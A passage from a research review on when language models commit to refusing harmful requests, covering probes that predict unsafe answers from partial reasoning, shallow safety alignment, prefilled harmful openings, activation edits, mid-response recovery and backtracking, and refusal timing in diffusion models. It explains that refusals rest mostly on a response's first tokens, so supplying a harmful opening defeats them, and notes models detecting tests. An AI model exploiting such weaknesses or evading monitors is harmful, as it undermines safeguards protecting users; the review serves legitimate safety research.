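Part of the gain comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the whole response, including the thinking, and 22.4 percent of the R1 family's StrongREJECT responses combined unsafe thinking with a safe answer. Skipping the thinking removes those failures automatically, but they are too few to explain a rise from 36.4 to 99.7 percent, so the final answers must have changed too. The study used only harmful prompts, so it did not measure unnecessary refusals. Ri and colleagues' results suggest that some of the improvement would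 come with more refusals of harmless requests.

The same harmful prompt often leads to an unsafe response when the model writes out its reasoning first and a safe one when it doesn't. So even when the outcome looks certain at the end of the prompt, it can depend on reasoning the model has not yet written.

Training can also change how well a probe can read the early signal. Ri and colleagues retrained their models with several published safety methods. Two that used reasoning written by other models lowered the first-token AUROC by about 0.11, while those that used the model's own reasoning left it roughly unchanged. A probe built for one version of a model may therefore need retraining for the next.

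### Predicting safety from partial reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) examines whether a monitor could predict an unsafe answer while the model was still reasoning. The models tested, which other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning data without further safety training, often answered harmful prompts. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model respond, and trained a probe on the last-layer activation at the end of the sentence.

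They report F1 scores for identifying safe answers. F1 combines the share of predicted safe answers that really are safe with the share of safe answers that the monitor finds, and 100 is perfect. With the complete reasoning of s1.1-7B, activations gave better predictions than text:

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
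| ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text classifier | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier on the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

On a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as length. The text could mislead, since harmful answers followed some chains of thought that called the request illegal and others that looked harmless.

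The probe's advantage is less consistent than this table suggests. For two distilled DeepSeek models, the probe had the higher F1, but the best text classifier matched or exceeded it on a measure that covers all thresholds (53.2 against 52.7, and 61.1 against 54.2). Part of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better choice of threshold.

#### How many sentences ahead

To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues varied how many sentences of reasoning the probe was given and how many were still to come. Probes trained for this task scored 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences, even when the answer was another 50 sentences away. With at most five sentences, their scores for distant answers fell to between 35 and 40. Probes trained only on complete reasoning did better than these on partial reasoning. Their F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and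 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction needs about half the reasoning.

This looks much less favourable to early prediction than the results of Ri and colleagues, partly because the scores are on different scales. If the probe's scores for safe and unsafe answers form two bell curves of equal width, and 27 percent of answers are safe, an F1 of 50 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 and an F1 of 77 to about 0.93. By this rough conversion, prediction before any reasoning was still weaker than the AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 that Ri and colleagues found. Their models had received more safety training, which may make the outcome easier to predict from the prompt.

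Some outcomes are harder to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that sometimes emits a marker when it detects a test. Just before the reasoning began, the best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Most directions taken from other work performed close to chance.

### When an answer forms

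Questions with a small set of possible answers allow more precise measurements. In their study of yes-or-no arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues did not need a probe to define commitment. At each token, they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Each P is the model's probability of writing that answer next, summed over the accepted wordings. The study's 88 percent threshold for commitment corresponds to |δ| ≥ 2. The measure is exact, but it depends on the chosen wordings. It also works only in retrospect, because it requires that the preference never change afterwards.

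Probes could recover δ from the activations, with a correlation of about 0.95 when training and test prompts had the same format. When Zhang and colleagues tested a probe on a reworded format missing from its training data, the correlation fell to about 0.4. A probe trained on all the formats worked well, so the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently. A monitor trained on one style of prompt could therefore fail on another even if the process that determines the model's output stays the same.

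#### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the final choice of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Probes that used one token at a time were near chance, but attention probes, which learn to combine the activations of all the tokens so far, worked. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the attention probes predicted the answer well from the start of the reasoning, long before another language model could infer it from the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, they started close to chance and improved at about the same rate as that model's predictions. Stopping the reasoning when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

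#### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for a single step at which the answer becomes stable. They stopped the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. This boundary is based on forced answers, so it can differ from the commitment point that restarts would give.

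In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to MATH problems, confidence usually jumped, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the boundary's position depends more on the model than on difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues stress difficulty. They may differ because Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest commitment.

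After the boundary, models often kept expressing doubt and rechecking their work, but the forced answer stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. But their corruption test shows that it can affect the answer. In that test, they altered a share of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems, either before or after the boundary.

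| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary do much more damage than errors after it, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers tested earlier errors, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct later steps to use. When they instead corrupted half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28 percent of runs. Later text normally doesn't change the answer because the two agree, but it can if it contains errors.

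Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to detect the boundary during generation. Their abstract reports savings of up to 55 percent of the reasoning, and their conclusion gives 35 percent. The larger figure comes from the most favourable combinations of model and benchmark, such as Gemma on MATH problems, where the probe missed the boundary in 25 percent of traces and fired too early in 16 percent. For GPT-OSS-20B on the same benchmark, stopping at the first positive prediction saved 39 percent of tokens and kept 89 percent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five positive predictions in a row saved 26 percent of tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy.

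### Early signs of a wrong answer

A stable answer can still be wrong. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict errors without access to activations. They used measures computed from a model's next-token probabilities, such as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. For each of 23 combinations of model and task, they trained one classifier on the full reasoning and others on the first 128 to 2,048 tokens.

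In 14 combinations, an early section predicted errors better than the full text. Thoria and colleagues call these "committed failures" and interpret them as cases where the model settles on a wrong approach early. In the other nine, which they call "persistent uncertainty", the full text was generally best. GPT-OSS-20B was in the first group for one set of mathematics problems and in the second for another, so the same model does not always show the same pattern.

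The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is thin. The average advantage of the early section was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combinations were classed as committed because their advantage was positive, so it is not further evidence that all 14 had a positive advantage, as the researchers emphasise. The researchers also picked the best of several early sections, which favours a positive result even when the true difference is zero. Three combinations gave stronger evidence, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

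### From predictable to fixed

A probe at the end of the prompt cannot show that the model has already decided, although its success is often taken to mean that. For a given prompt, the activations there are the same in every run, apart from small rounding differences, so the probe, like a filter on the request, can only detect differences between prompts. The same is nearly true at the first thinking token, when most runs begin with the same word.

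Prompts whose verdict varies between runs can be fairly common without lowering the probe's score much. Suppose a share s of prompts are equally likely to lead to refusal or compliance, and that half of the rest always lead to refusal and half always to compliance. A probe that knew every outcome probability exactly would have an AUROC of 1 − s²/2. It would score 0.98 if 20 percent of prompts had evenly split outcomes, and about 0.90 if 45 percent did.

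A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 still makes many errors when the outcome is rare. If 1 answer in 100 is unsafe and the probe's scores for safe and unsafe answers form bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 percent of safe answers catches 57 percent of unsafe ones, and about nine in ten flagged answers are actually safe.

Agreement between repeated runs provides information that a single run lacks. Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question from three models. Disagreement among the answers predicted errors with a score of about 0.78, against about 0.42 for uncertainty measures from one run. Adding those measures to the agreement rate raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, because the model then looks certain.

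A poor probe score does not show that the outcome is still undecided. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes scored near chance on the same reasoning from which attention probes could read the answer.

The most direct test would use prompts that the model refuses in only some runs. A researcher would train a probe at each sentence to predict which runs of the same prompt end in refusal, then compare its predictions with the outcomes of restarts from the same sentences. Topic and difficulty could not help the probe, since they would be identical in every run. None of these studies reports that comparison.

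Changing a model's reasoning can change its answer even when the answer is predictable beforehand and usually stays the same without the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the activations of five small models from just before they began to reason. On questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probes predicted the models' answers with an AUROC of 0.988 or higher. In most of the tasks tested, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis seldom changed the answers. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer made every model change its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

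## Changing the first words or activations of a response

Cox and colleagues replaced a model's whole chain of thought, but changing a single word or activation can also reverse an outcome. These smaller changes usually work best near the start of a response, largely because of how developers train models to refuse.

### Why refusal depends on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which have had no safety training. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, gave each pair of models the same instruction and the same first part of the answer, and measured how differently the two would continue:

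D = Σ p_chat(w) log(p_chat(w)/p_base(w))

The sum is over every possible next token w. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

Some of the early difference probably has nothing to do with safety, because chat training also changes how a model opens an ordinary answer. In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence, Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. With "I apologize" alone, about 14 percent of responses were still harmful. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and base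 models learn this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful responses by changing only the opening.

It also gives a model little reason to learn more than that. People who write example refusals begin them at the first word and do not interrupt a half-finished harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. The probability of a harmful response h with first token h₁ is

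P(h) = P(h₁) × P(rest of h | h₁)

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor, even if the second stays close to 1. Many attacks exploit this by getting the model past its usual refusal opening.

To reduce the second factor, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal came at the start half the time and otherwise followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained on harmless requests with the model's original responses to keep it useful. They then tested the model by starting its response with the first tokens of a harmful answer.

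| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful responses before training | Harmful responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. Ordinary answers got only slightly worse, with the win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. This kind of training is the remedy Li and colleagues derive from their theory. The test went no deeper than the training examples, so it does not show whether the model learned to recover at greater depths.

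Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the opening of responses during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its share of harmful responses from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. When they penalised changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards, the share rose to only 4.6 percent. Protecting the opening was therefore enough to preserve most refusals on ordinary requests.

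### Fixing a single opening word

The opening can be as short as one word. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the first tokens of a model's refusals "safety trigger tokens" in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. In the refusals they collected from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open models, the first token was always "I". In two older open models, it was "I" in about 87 percent of refusals.

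Gu and colleagues' method fixes the first token of every response, drawing it from the tokens that open the model's own refusals, then lets the model continue normally. They tested it on four open models with eight kinds of attack prompt. In Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rates of two attacks from 100 percent to 6 and 46 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective attack's success rate fell from 96 to 38 percent. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no standard refusal phrase. Two people checked 50 supposedly safe responses per model and found no harmful continuations.

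Forcing a response to begin with "I" can make a model more likely to refuse, even though a helpful answer can also begin that way, as in "I'd be happy to". This works because forcing the first token has the same effect as keeping only the runs in which the model would have drawn that token by chance. Suppose a model refuses an attack prompt in 10 percent of runs, and that all of the refusals and 5 percent of the other answers begin with "I". Forcing "I" then raises the chance of refusal from 10 percent to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or 69 percent.

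The same calculation predicts more false refusals. If the model refuses a harmless request in 1 percent of runs and a fifth of its other answers open with "I", forcing it to open with "I" raises the refusal rate to about 5 percent. In the experiments, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 12.0 to 20.8 percent in Gemma-2-9B and by 1 to 2 points in the other three models. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed. On a coding test, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.0 to 63.4 percent and Gemma-2-9B from 58.5 to 51.8 percent, even after software removed the extra introductory text. Gu and colleagues understate these losses when they call them "extremely marginal".

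### REACT: one edit to one activation

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of timing in *REACT*. They changed the activation at a single token near the start of the chain of thought and left the rest of generation alone. They tested three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

To design the edit, they collected 170 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They began with the average difference between the safe and unsafe activations at the third token. They then adjusted it on 32 of the pairs to make the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. The result is a list of numbers called a direction, δ. The model writes the first tokens normally, and the software then replaces the activation h with

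h′ = h + g × α × δ

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The gate g is 1 if a simple classifier flags the request as harmful and 0 otherwise.

In the main experiment, the 8B model responded three times to each of 273 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the reasoning and the answer separately, and a response counted as safe only if both passed. The edit raised the share of safe responses from 29.06 to 82.05 percent. With the edit, the model refused 5.40 percent of 500 harmless requests, compared with 5.33 percent without it.

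| Method | Safe, StrongREJECT | Safe, second harmful set | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.06% | 47.48% | 5.33% |
| AlphaSteer | 31.87% | 47.63% | 5.60% |
| CAST | 65.08% | 70.00% | 5.47% |
| Edit at the end of the prompt | 71.31% | 69.85% | 5.47% |
| REACT | 82.05% | 74.96% | 5.40% |
| REACT without the gate | 82.05% | 75.11% | 10.67% |

The second set contains 450 prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it is a weaker test of generalisation. CAST and AlphaSteer are earlier methods that also edit activations. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used their own training data to rebuild both, so the original versions might score differently.

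The most informative comparison applies the same kind of edit at the end of the prompt, just before generation starts. This achieved 80 percent of REACT's gain on StrongREJECT. A version without a gate reached 78.02 percent in a single run. Most of what the edit can change could therefore already be steered before the first token, and waiting until the third token added only a little.

Repeated intervention did better than either. SafeThink uses a separate monitor to check the first three reasoning steps and inserts corrective phrases. An adapted version reached 88.03 percent, against 79.85 percent for REACT in the same setup. However, the monitor was Llama Guard, the same classifier that later judged the responses.

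#### Separating timing from the quality of the edit

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues first trained a separate direction for each of the first five tokens. The gain on StrongREJECT was largest at the third token in all three models, and in the 8B model it disappeared at the fourth. The fourth token may have been too late, or training may have produced a poor direction for it.

Directions trained separately can also differ in length, and a longer one pushes the activation further. To separate these effects, the researchers took the direction trained at the third token, kept its length fixed, and applied it at each of the first nine tokens. The table shows the gain in fully safe responses, in percentage points.

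| Edited token | 1.5B, separate directions | 7B, separate directions | 8B, separate directions | 8B, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.2 | +9.3 | +6.4 | +7.8 |
| 2nd | +12.0 | +14.3 | +40.9 | +55.2 |
| 3rd | +17.8 | +38.7 | +49.7 | +49.5 |
| 4th | +12.5 | +36.9 | 0.0 | +45.4 |
| 5th | +4.6 | +11.6 | −1.8 | +27.5 |
| 6th | | | | +39.0 |
| 7th | | | | +8.3 |
| 8th | | | | +10.9 |
| 9th | | | | +12.2 |

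At the fourth token, the shared direction gained 45 points, whereas the separately trained one had gained nothing. The fourth token could therefore still be steered, and the earlier lack of gain came from a poor direction. Training at that token was also unreliable. Three new attempts gained 28.6, −0.5 and 6.4 points, whereas three attempts at the third token all gained about 49.

With the shared direction, the effect remained large through the sixth token and fell sharply at the seventh. This control also has a weakness, because a direction trained at the third token may suit nearby tokens better than distant ones. The drop shows that this particular edit stops working well, but another small edit, such as a direction designed for the eighth token, might still work later.

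#### Different openings

The researchers also forced the 8B model to start its reasoning with a neutral phrase and applied the shared direction at successive tokens after that phrase.

| Forced opening | Token where the edit worked best | Safe without the edit | Safe with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2nd | 28.2% | 83.4% |
| "First," | 6th | 64.2% | 76.4% |
| "Initially," | 6th | 65.5% | 80.3% |
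| "First, let me think." | 10th | 78.3% | 85.8% |

After each phrase, the edit worked best at the fourth token the model itself generated. With the longest phrase, this was the tenth token overall, by which point the edit had lost most of its effect in the original test. The best moment to edit therefore depends on where the model is in its opening, not on the token's position in the whole response.

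The phrases themselves had a surprisingly large effect. "First, let me think." raised the share of safe responses by 50 points without any change to the activations, nearly as much as the edit did. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the same 8B model is sensitive to opening sentences. The phrases left fewer unsafe responses for the edit to correct, which is one reason its gains were smaller after them.

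#### How the edit takes effect

Without the edit, the 8B model's reasoning usually begins "Okay, so I". The edit at the third token changed the next word in 256 of the 272 pairs of responses checked, always from "I" to "the".

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared three interventions to find out whether this word was responsible. The full edit raised the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT by 50.67 points. Changing the next word without editing the activation raised it by 49.57 points, about 98 percent as much. Editing the activation but forcing the original next word lowered it by 0.24 points. At this token, the edit works almost entirely by making the model choose a different word.

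The original model writes "I" as its fourth token about 95 percent of the time, so ordinary restarts would rarely produce the safer alternative, "the".

#### Prediction and control

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an unedited response would be unsafe. On StrongREJECT, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.648 at the end of the prompt to 0.714 at the third token and 0.750 at the fifth, but the gain from the shared edit fell from 55 points at the second token to 27 at the fifth. As with the first-token probes described earlier, the position where a probe predicts best is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

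The decline in control is better established than the improvement in prediction. With 272 examples, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.035, about as large as the rise between the third and fifth tokens. On the second harmful set, the AUROCs at those tokens were 0.676 and 0.675.

#### How far the results extend

The large gains come from small distilled models that answered most harmful prompts unsafely before the edit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran one test on Qwen3-8B, which already gave safe responses about 80 percent of the time. Its score rose 5.9 points with an edit at the first token and fell 4.8 points with an edit at the fifth. The unedited model's scores ranged from 76.6 to 81.7 percent in that test, so differences of this size could be mostly chance.

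Most of the measurements also rely on one judge, Llama Guard. In a smaller check, one person labelled 100 pairs of responses from each harmful set. The share they judged safe rose from 33 to 87 percent on StrongREJECT and from 41 to 63 percent on the second set. This supports the overall result, though the gain was smaller on the second set. A 53-point gain on 273 prompts is too large to be due to chance, but those prompts cover only a small part of what users might ask.

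The figures for harmless requests are also limited. Those requests were short everyday instructions, with a median length of nine words, so they do not test whether the gate would mistake a legitimate question about poisons or weapons for a harmful one.

### Turning back deep into a response

If safety training affects only the opening, a model that has written hundreds of harmful tokens should be hard to redirect. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They supplied the beginning of a long harmful answer, written by a deliberately misaligned model, and checked whether the tested model refused within the next 50 tokens. On one benchmark, 25 harmful tokens reduced most models' refusal rates from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens.

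Their remedy uses the short marker that chat software places before each of the model's turns. Inserting this marker into the middle of a response often makes the model reconsider and refuse. One version of the method works as follows:

1. Pause at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and make a temporary copy of the text so far.
2. Insert the marker in the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens.
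3. If those tokens contain a refusal, stop the original response and return the refusal.
4. Otherwise, discard the copy and continue the original response.

With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. A second version inserts the marker but generates no text, and uses a probe on the activations at the marker to determine whether to stop the response. Probes at the marker were more than 99.5 percent accurate on validation data, and clearly better than probes at the last word the model had written.

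The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The harmful tests supplied 500 tokens from answers to prompts in four benchmarks. False refusals were measured on XSTest.

| Method | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0 to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Marker and short continuation | 79.2 to 93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker and probe | 99.7 to 100% | 0.4% |

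The false-refusal figures are not directly comparable, because those for the two marker methods appear to include only responses that the checks stopped. The model's own refusals would add to them. On seven ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, the marker methods wrongly stopped at most 1.8 percent of responses.

The probe remained nearly perfect up to 2,500 tokens. This shows that harmful text is easy to detect once there is a lot of it, but it doesn't show that the model has recovered, because the software stops the response. The version with a short continuation is better evidence of recovery because the model writes the refusal itself. That version worked less well in models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model.

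The marker probably works because it makes the middle of a response look like the start of a turn, which is where refusal training acts. The model retains its preference for refusing harmful requests hundreds of tokens into a response, but it seldom acts on that preference when it continues as usual.

Recovery training of the kind Qi and colleagues introduced was less effective at this depth. Across the models tested, refusals fell to about 40 percent after 500 harmful tokens, far more than the 100 covered by the original training recipe. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also weakened the effect. After 50 steps, refusals in Gemma-2-9B fell from 90 to 10 percent when the response began with 100 harmful tokens. The probe at the marker still caught more than 99 percent after 1,000 steps.

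### Training a model to retract its words

When a model refuses partway through a response, the harmful text it has already written remains. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a reset token when a response becomes unsafe. The software then discards the response so far, and the model starts again.

In the first stage of training, the model saw unsafe partial responses followed by a reset and a safe answer. In the second, it learned from pairs of responses to prefer a reset when the text was unsafe and to avoid one when the text was safe. After the first stage, Llama-3-8B reset only 0.2 percent of its responses to 1,033 harmful prompts. After the second, it reset 49.9 percent, and 1.5 percent of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2 percent for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, 6.1 percent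 of responses were unsafe when it was trained with resets and 10.8 percent when it was trained without them.

The advantage was much larger when the researchers supplied a harmful opening:

| Model | Unsafe without reset training | Unsafe with reset training | Responses reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |

Resets also made repeated attempts less likely to succeed. When the researchers sampled ten responses to each harmful prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 percent of prompts, compared with 16 percent for the model with resets. Attack prompts produced by automated search still succeeded against the two reset-trained models 16.5 to 60 percent of the time.

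Many of the resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset about half of its responses to harmful prompts, although only about 5 percent were unsafe without the method. The comparison isn't exact, because a model that can reset may also start unsafe responses more often. Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discarded safe text. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the first usable token by about a second on average and reduced useful output per second by about 12 percent. The models almost never reset during ordinary tasks.

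A full reset discards a long, useful answer even if only one sentence is bad. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore introduced a way to go back to any point and replace only the harmful part, but the model had to repeat the harmful passage before rewriting it. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, replaced this repetition with a command to delete the last X tokens. The software keeps a small buffer so that it can remove the text before the user sees it.

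The training examples were good answers with harmful passages inserted, so each had a known passage to delete and a known continuation. Reinforcement learning followed, with another language model as judge. A safe response earned 1 point, whether it needed no correction or the model had corrected it well. An unsafe response with no correction lost 1 point, an unnecessary deletion lost 0.5, and a failed correction lost 0.2.

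Harmful text inserted in the middle of a response led to an unsafe result in 3 to 7 percent of cases for five modified Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, compared with 68 to 81 percent for the original models. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. Those tests give little information about false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Sel and colleagues also tested where in a response retraction mattered, using ordinary harmful requests. The attack success rate was 1 percent with retraction available throughout, 7 percent with it disabled only in the middle of the response, and 18 percent with it disabled completely. About a third of the protection therefore came from corrections in the middle, which a check limited to the opening could not have made.

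In both the reset method and the deletion command, the retracted text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement. Without training to retract text, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 85 percent of the time after a harmful opening. After the training, it could process the same words and still produce a safe answer. The early commitment in these experiments is therefore a learned tendency to continue what the model has started, and generating one token at a time does not require it. A commitment point measured before such training may not hold afterwards.

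## Language models that fill in text by denoising

Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order, so researchers can vary when the model writes a word separately from where the word appears in the response. Experiments on autoregressive text cannot show whether the opening words matter because the model writes them first or because they come first in the response.

In practice, these models use little of that freedom. At each step, the software usually keeps the most confident predictions. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, recorded the order in which LLaDA filled 128 positions over 32 steps. The average position of newly written tokens rose almost linearly, for harmless and harmful prompts alike. Dream and a third model, MMaDA, also wrote mostly from left to right. Many systems enforce part of this order by dividing the response into blocks and finishing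 one block before starting the next. Researchers therefore have to intervene to separate writing order from text position.

### Varying the position

Wang and colleagues first recorded the denoising steps and text positions at which "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction. In both LLaDA and Dream, these were within the first 8 percent of steps and the first 8 percent of positions. Because the models generate text nearly left to right, this result cannot separate the effect of the step from that of the position.

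The researchers then wrote "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at one of five positions in the response before denoising began, and the model filled in the rest of the 128 tokens. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT for the base models.

| Start of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal inserted | 86.26% | 66.45% |
| Beginning of the response | 7.67% | 10.86% |
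| 12.5% of the way through | 16.61% | 24.60% |
| 25% | 35.14% | 35.78% |
| 50% | 35.46% | 48.56% |
| 75% | 41.85% | 60.38% |

A compliant phrase inserted in the same way made the safety-trained versions less safe, again most strongly at the beginning.

Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens written early affect safety wherever they appear in the text. The LLaDA results support this, since a refusal three quarters of the way through still removed about half of the unsafe answers. In Dream, it removed only 9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with about 300 prompts.

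The judge may also account for part of the effect, because it reads the inserted sentence along with everything else. In one published example, Wang and colleagues present the base model's answer as safe, although it begins by promoting a militarist group and turns into a refusal only at the inserted sentence.

This experiment varies only the position, because the refusal is always in place before the first step. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that when a token is written also matters. They took harmful answers to 150 prompts, revealed them one token at a time, and measured how differently safety-trained and base versions of LLaDA predicted each next token. Qi and colleagues made the same comparison for autoregressive models. The difference was large in the first few steps and then fell quickly with left-to-right and confidence-based orders, and also with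 random order, where an early token could be anywhere in the text.

Wang and colleagues call this dependence on the earliest steps "shallow-step alignment". However, part of the fall that Jeung and colleagues measured would probably occur even without safety training. As more of the surrounding text appears, each remaining position has fewer plausible choices, so any two competent models should disagree less.

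### Varying the step

Wang and colleagues tested how late in generation inserting a refusal word remains effective, using a mixed set of 100 harmful prompts. At a chosen step between 1 and 64, the software checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position. If so, it wrote the word there; otherwise, it left the run unchanged. Writing the word in the earliest steps lowered the base models' attack success rate, but the benefit faded after about step 8. In the safety-trained models, the rate returned to its usual level when the word was written at around steps 16 to 32.

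The fading could come from how the test selects prompts. Suppose that writing the word always cuts the attack success rate from 80 to 20 percent among the prompts that qualify. If half of the prompts qualify at step 2 and 5 percent qualify at step 32, the overall rate falls by 30 percentage points at step 2 but only 3 at step 32. The curve fades even though the word has the same effect on qualifying prompts at both steps. Refusal words concentrate in the early steps, so fewer prompts probably qualify later, and those that do may be unusual.

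Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, avoided this problem by forcing "Sorry" into the first position of every response, whatever LLaDA had predicted. They inserted it at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64, using prompts designed to get around safety training. Earlier insertion worked better, and an early "Sorry" cut the attack success rate by about 22.6 points more than one inserted midway. They tested each of these steps on the same kind of prompt with no filter, so selection cannot explain the result.

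A "Sorry" inserted late probably replaces an opening that LLaDA has already written and leaves the rest of the answer in place. The experiment therefore shows that one word is no longer enough to change the rest of the answer at that stage, though a larger change could still work.

### Signals that appear and disappear

Nearly all unsafe answers had refusal words among their intermediate predictions, but few had them in the final text. To see how safe answers differ, Wang and colleagues followed the first 16 positions through denoising. They counted a refusal signal as active at a position while the combined probability of refusal words there stayed above a threshold, about 0.6 percent for LLaDA and 0.2 percent for Dream. Persistence is the longest unbroken run of active steps before the software fills the position.

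| Model and final answer | Refusal word predicted | Refusal word written | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

A refusal signal at one step therefore doesn't settle whether the model will refuse. If safe and unsafe answers were equally common, knowing that LLaDA had predicted a refusal word at some step would raise the chance of a safe answer from 50 to only 50.5 percent, while knowing that it had written the word into the text would raise the chance to 96 percent.

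Some of the signals in unsafe answers may not be refusals. The ten leading "refusal" words for LLaDA include "but", "information" and "provide". Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but the harmless responses they used were answers to coding tasks, where such words are rare.

The difference in persistence is also hard to interpret as a cause. A signal can last only while its position is still masked. If compliant words fill the opening early, any refusal signal there ends early too, so short persistence may result from compliance.

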